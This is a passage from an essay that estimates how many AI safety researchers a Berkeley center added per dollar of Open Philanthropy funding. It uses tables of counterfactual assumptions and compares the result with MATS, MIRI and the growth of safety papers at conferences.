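Of the 20 former doctoral students in the earlier table, 11 have jobs or recent research that clearly involve AI safety, broadly defined. Five of the 11 (Sadigh, Hadfield-Menell, Fernández Fisac, Shah and Gates) applied to Berkeley before the center launched. Gleave, Hendrycks and Toyer started later, and CHAI gives no starting year for Emmons, Chan and Filan. These counts exclude the other nine, including Watkins and Zhu, whose work may not involve safety.

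The interns who went on to work on safety are harder to count. CHAI lists 60 former interns, 13 of whom have traceable later careers in AI research or evaluation. The low estimate assumes that all 13 work on safety and that none of the other 47 do. The high estimate adds 23 of the 47, about half.

The next step is to guess how likely each person was to have had a similar career without the center. For those who applied before the launch, the range is 70 to 95 percent, since most could have worked with the same professors anyway. For the later doctoral students, it is 40 to 85 percent. The lower figure applies if the center was the main reason many of them came to Berkeley or took up safety. For interns, it is 75 to 95 percent, because an internship lasts only a few months and many interns had shown an interest in AI safety before they arrived.

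| Group | Working on safety (low) | Similar career anyway | Added (low) | Working on safety (high) | Similar career anyway | Added (high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral students who applied before the launch | 5 | 95% | 0.25 | 5 | 70% | 1.5 |
| Other doctoral students | 6 | 85% | 0.9 | 6 | 40% | 3.6 |
| Interns | 13 | 95% | 0.65 | 36 | 75% | 9 |
| **Total** | **24** | | **1.8** | **47** | | **14.1** |

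The center therefore added somewhere between two and 14 safety researchers. Open Philanthropy's $20.7 million comes to $11.5 million per researcher on the low estimate and about $1.5 million on the high one.

The assumption about interns matters most. This table starts from the high estimate and changes one assumption at a time to its low value:

| Assumption changed | Researchers added | Cost of each |
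|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1 | $1.5 million |
| Interns' chance of a similar career rises from 75% to 95% | 6.9 | $3.0 million |
| None of the untraced interns work on safety | 8.4 | $2.5 million |
| Later doctoral students' chance rises from 40% to 85% | 11.4 | $1.8 million |
| Earlier doctoral students' chance rises from 70% to 95% | 12.9 | $1.6 million |

Adding 20 percentage points to the interns' chance of a similar career without the center halves the total. If we start instead from the low estimate of 1.8, changing the chance for either interns or later doctoral students to its more favorable value raises the total to about 4.5.

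The cost figures overstate what was spent on training people, because the money also paid for research. If half went to research, each added researcher cost about $0.7 million to $5.7 million. The center may also have some of the money left.

The calculation also leaves out people whom the center influenced in other ways, including about 15 current doctoral students who are neither former interns in the table nor among the 20 graduates. If half of them go into safety, and they are as likely as the later graduates to have done so anyway, they add between one and 4.5 people. If one in 50 of the people who attended the 2020 workshop took up safety research because of it, that adds another three.

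Counting careers as either added or not added also misses people who would have entered the field later. If all 24 people in the low estimate would have become safety researchers without the center, but two years later, the center added 48 years of work, equal to 2.4 careers of 20 years. That is more than the 1.8 researchers in the low estimate, even though nobody's eventual career changed.

A head count also gives everyone equal weight. Shah leads the main safety team at Google DeepMind, so a 30 percent chance that he would not have had a similar career without the center may matter more than several new researchers in junior jobs. But someone else would probably lead the team if he did not, so the center's contribution there is the difference between Shah and the next-best candidate.

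### The same money spent elsewhere

Interns make up nearly two thirds of the added researchers in the high estimate. Their stipends were less than $20,000 each, so all 60 cost less than $1.2 million, under 6 percent of Open Philanthropy's total. That is about $130,000 in stipends for each researcher added through the internships on the high estimate, and $1.8 million on the low one. But the interns needed doctoral students and postdocs to supervise them, so these figures don't justify spending more on interns and less on everything else.

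For comparison, MATS would have spent about $12 million on its 446 alumni at its current rates for stipends and computing. If the roughly 357 who work on AI safety or security also had a 75 to 95 percent chance of a similar career without MATS, it added 18 to 89 people to the field, at about $135,000 to $670,000 each. Including housing, meals and staff would raise these costs, perhaps substantially.

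By this measure, a donor who only wants more safety researchers should prefer MATS to the center as a whole. The center's internship may be about as good as MATS, but nobody can tell without knowing what the other 47 interns went on to do.

Open Philanthropy did not have that choice in 2016, because MATS did not exist. It could have given more to MIRI, which later had a much larger budget than the center and spent about $6 million in 2019 and $7.5 million in 2020. At the end of 2020, MIRI announced that the main research program it had started in 2017 had made too little progress, and most of its engineers left. The center had no comparable failure, and it published its work where other academics could use it. The comparison is a little unfair to MIRI, which attempted riskier research and kept much of it private.

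Open Philanthropy could also have saved the money until there were better ways to spend it. The field has grown a lot since then. In 2019, three leading machine learning conferences accepted nine papers on AI safety, 0.3 percent of the total. The two held so far in 2026 accepted 999, or 8.3 percent. Most of the recent papers have no visible connection to a dedicated safety organization or funder. Many of the people the center brought into the field in 2017 would probably have entered it by now without the center.

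But waiting would have had a drawback, because training programs need experienced people, and MATS and Astra now rely partly on people from the center. Those people might have learned the same things elsewhere, though few places taught them in 2017. Some of the credit for the cheaper programs of the 2020s therefore belongs to the more expensive places that trained their staff and mentors, and the calculation above does not include the center's share.
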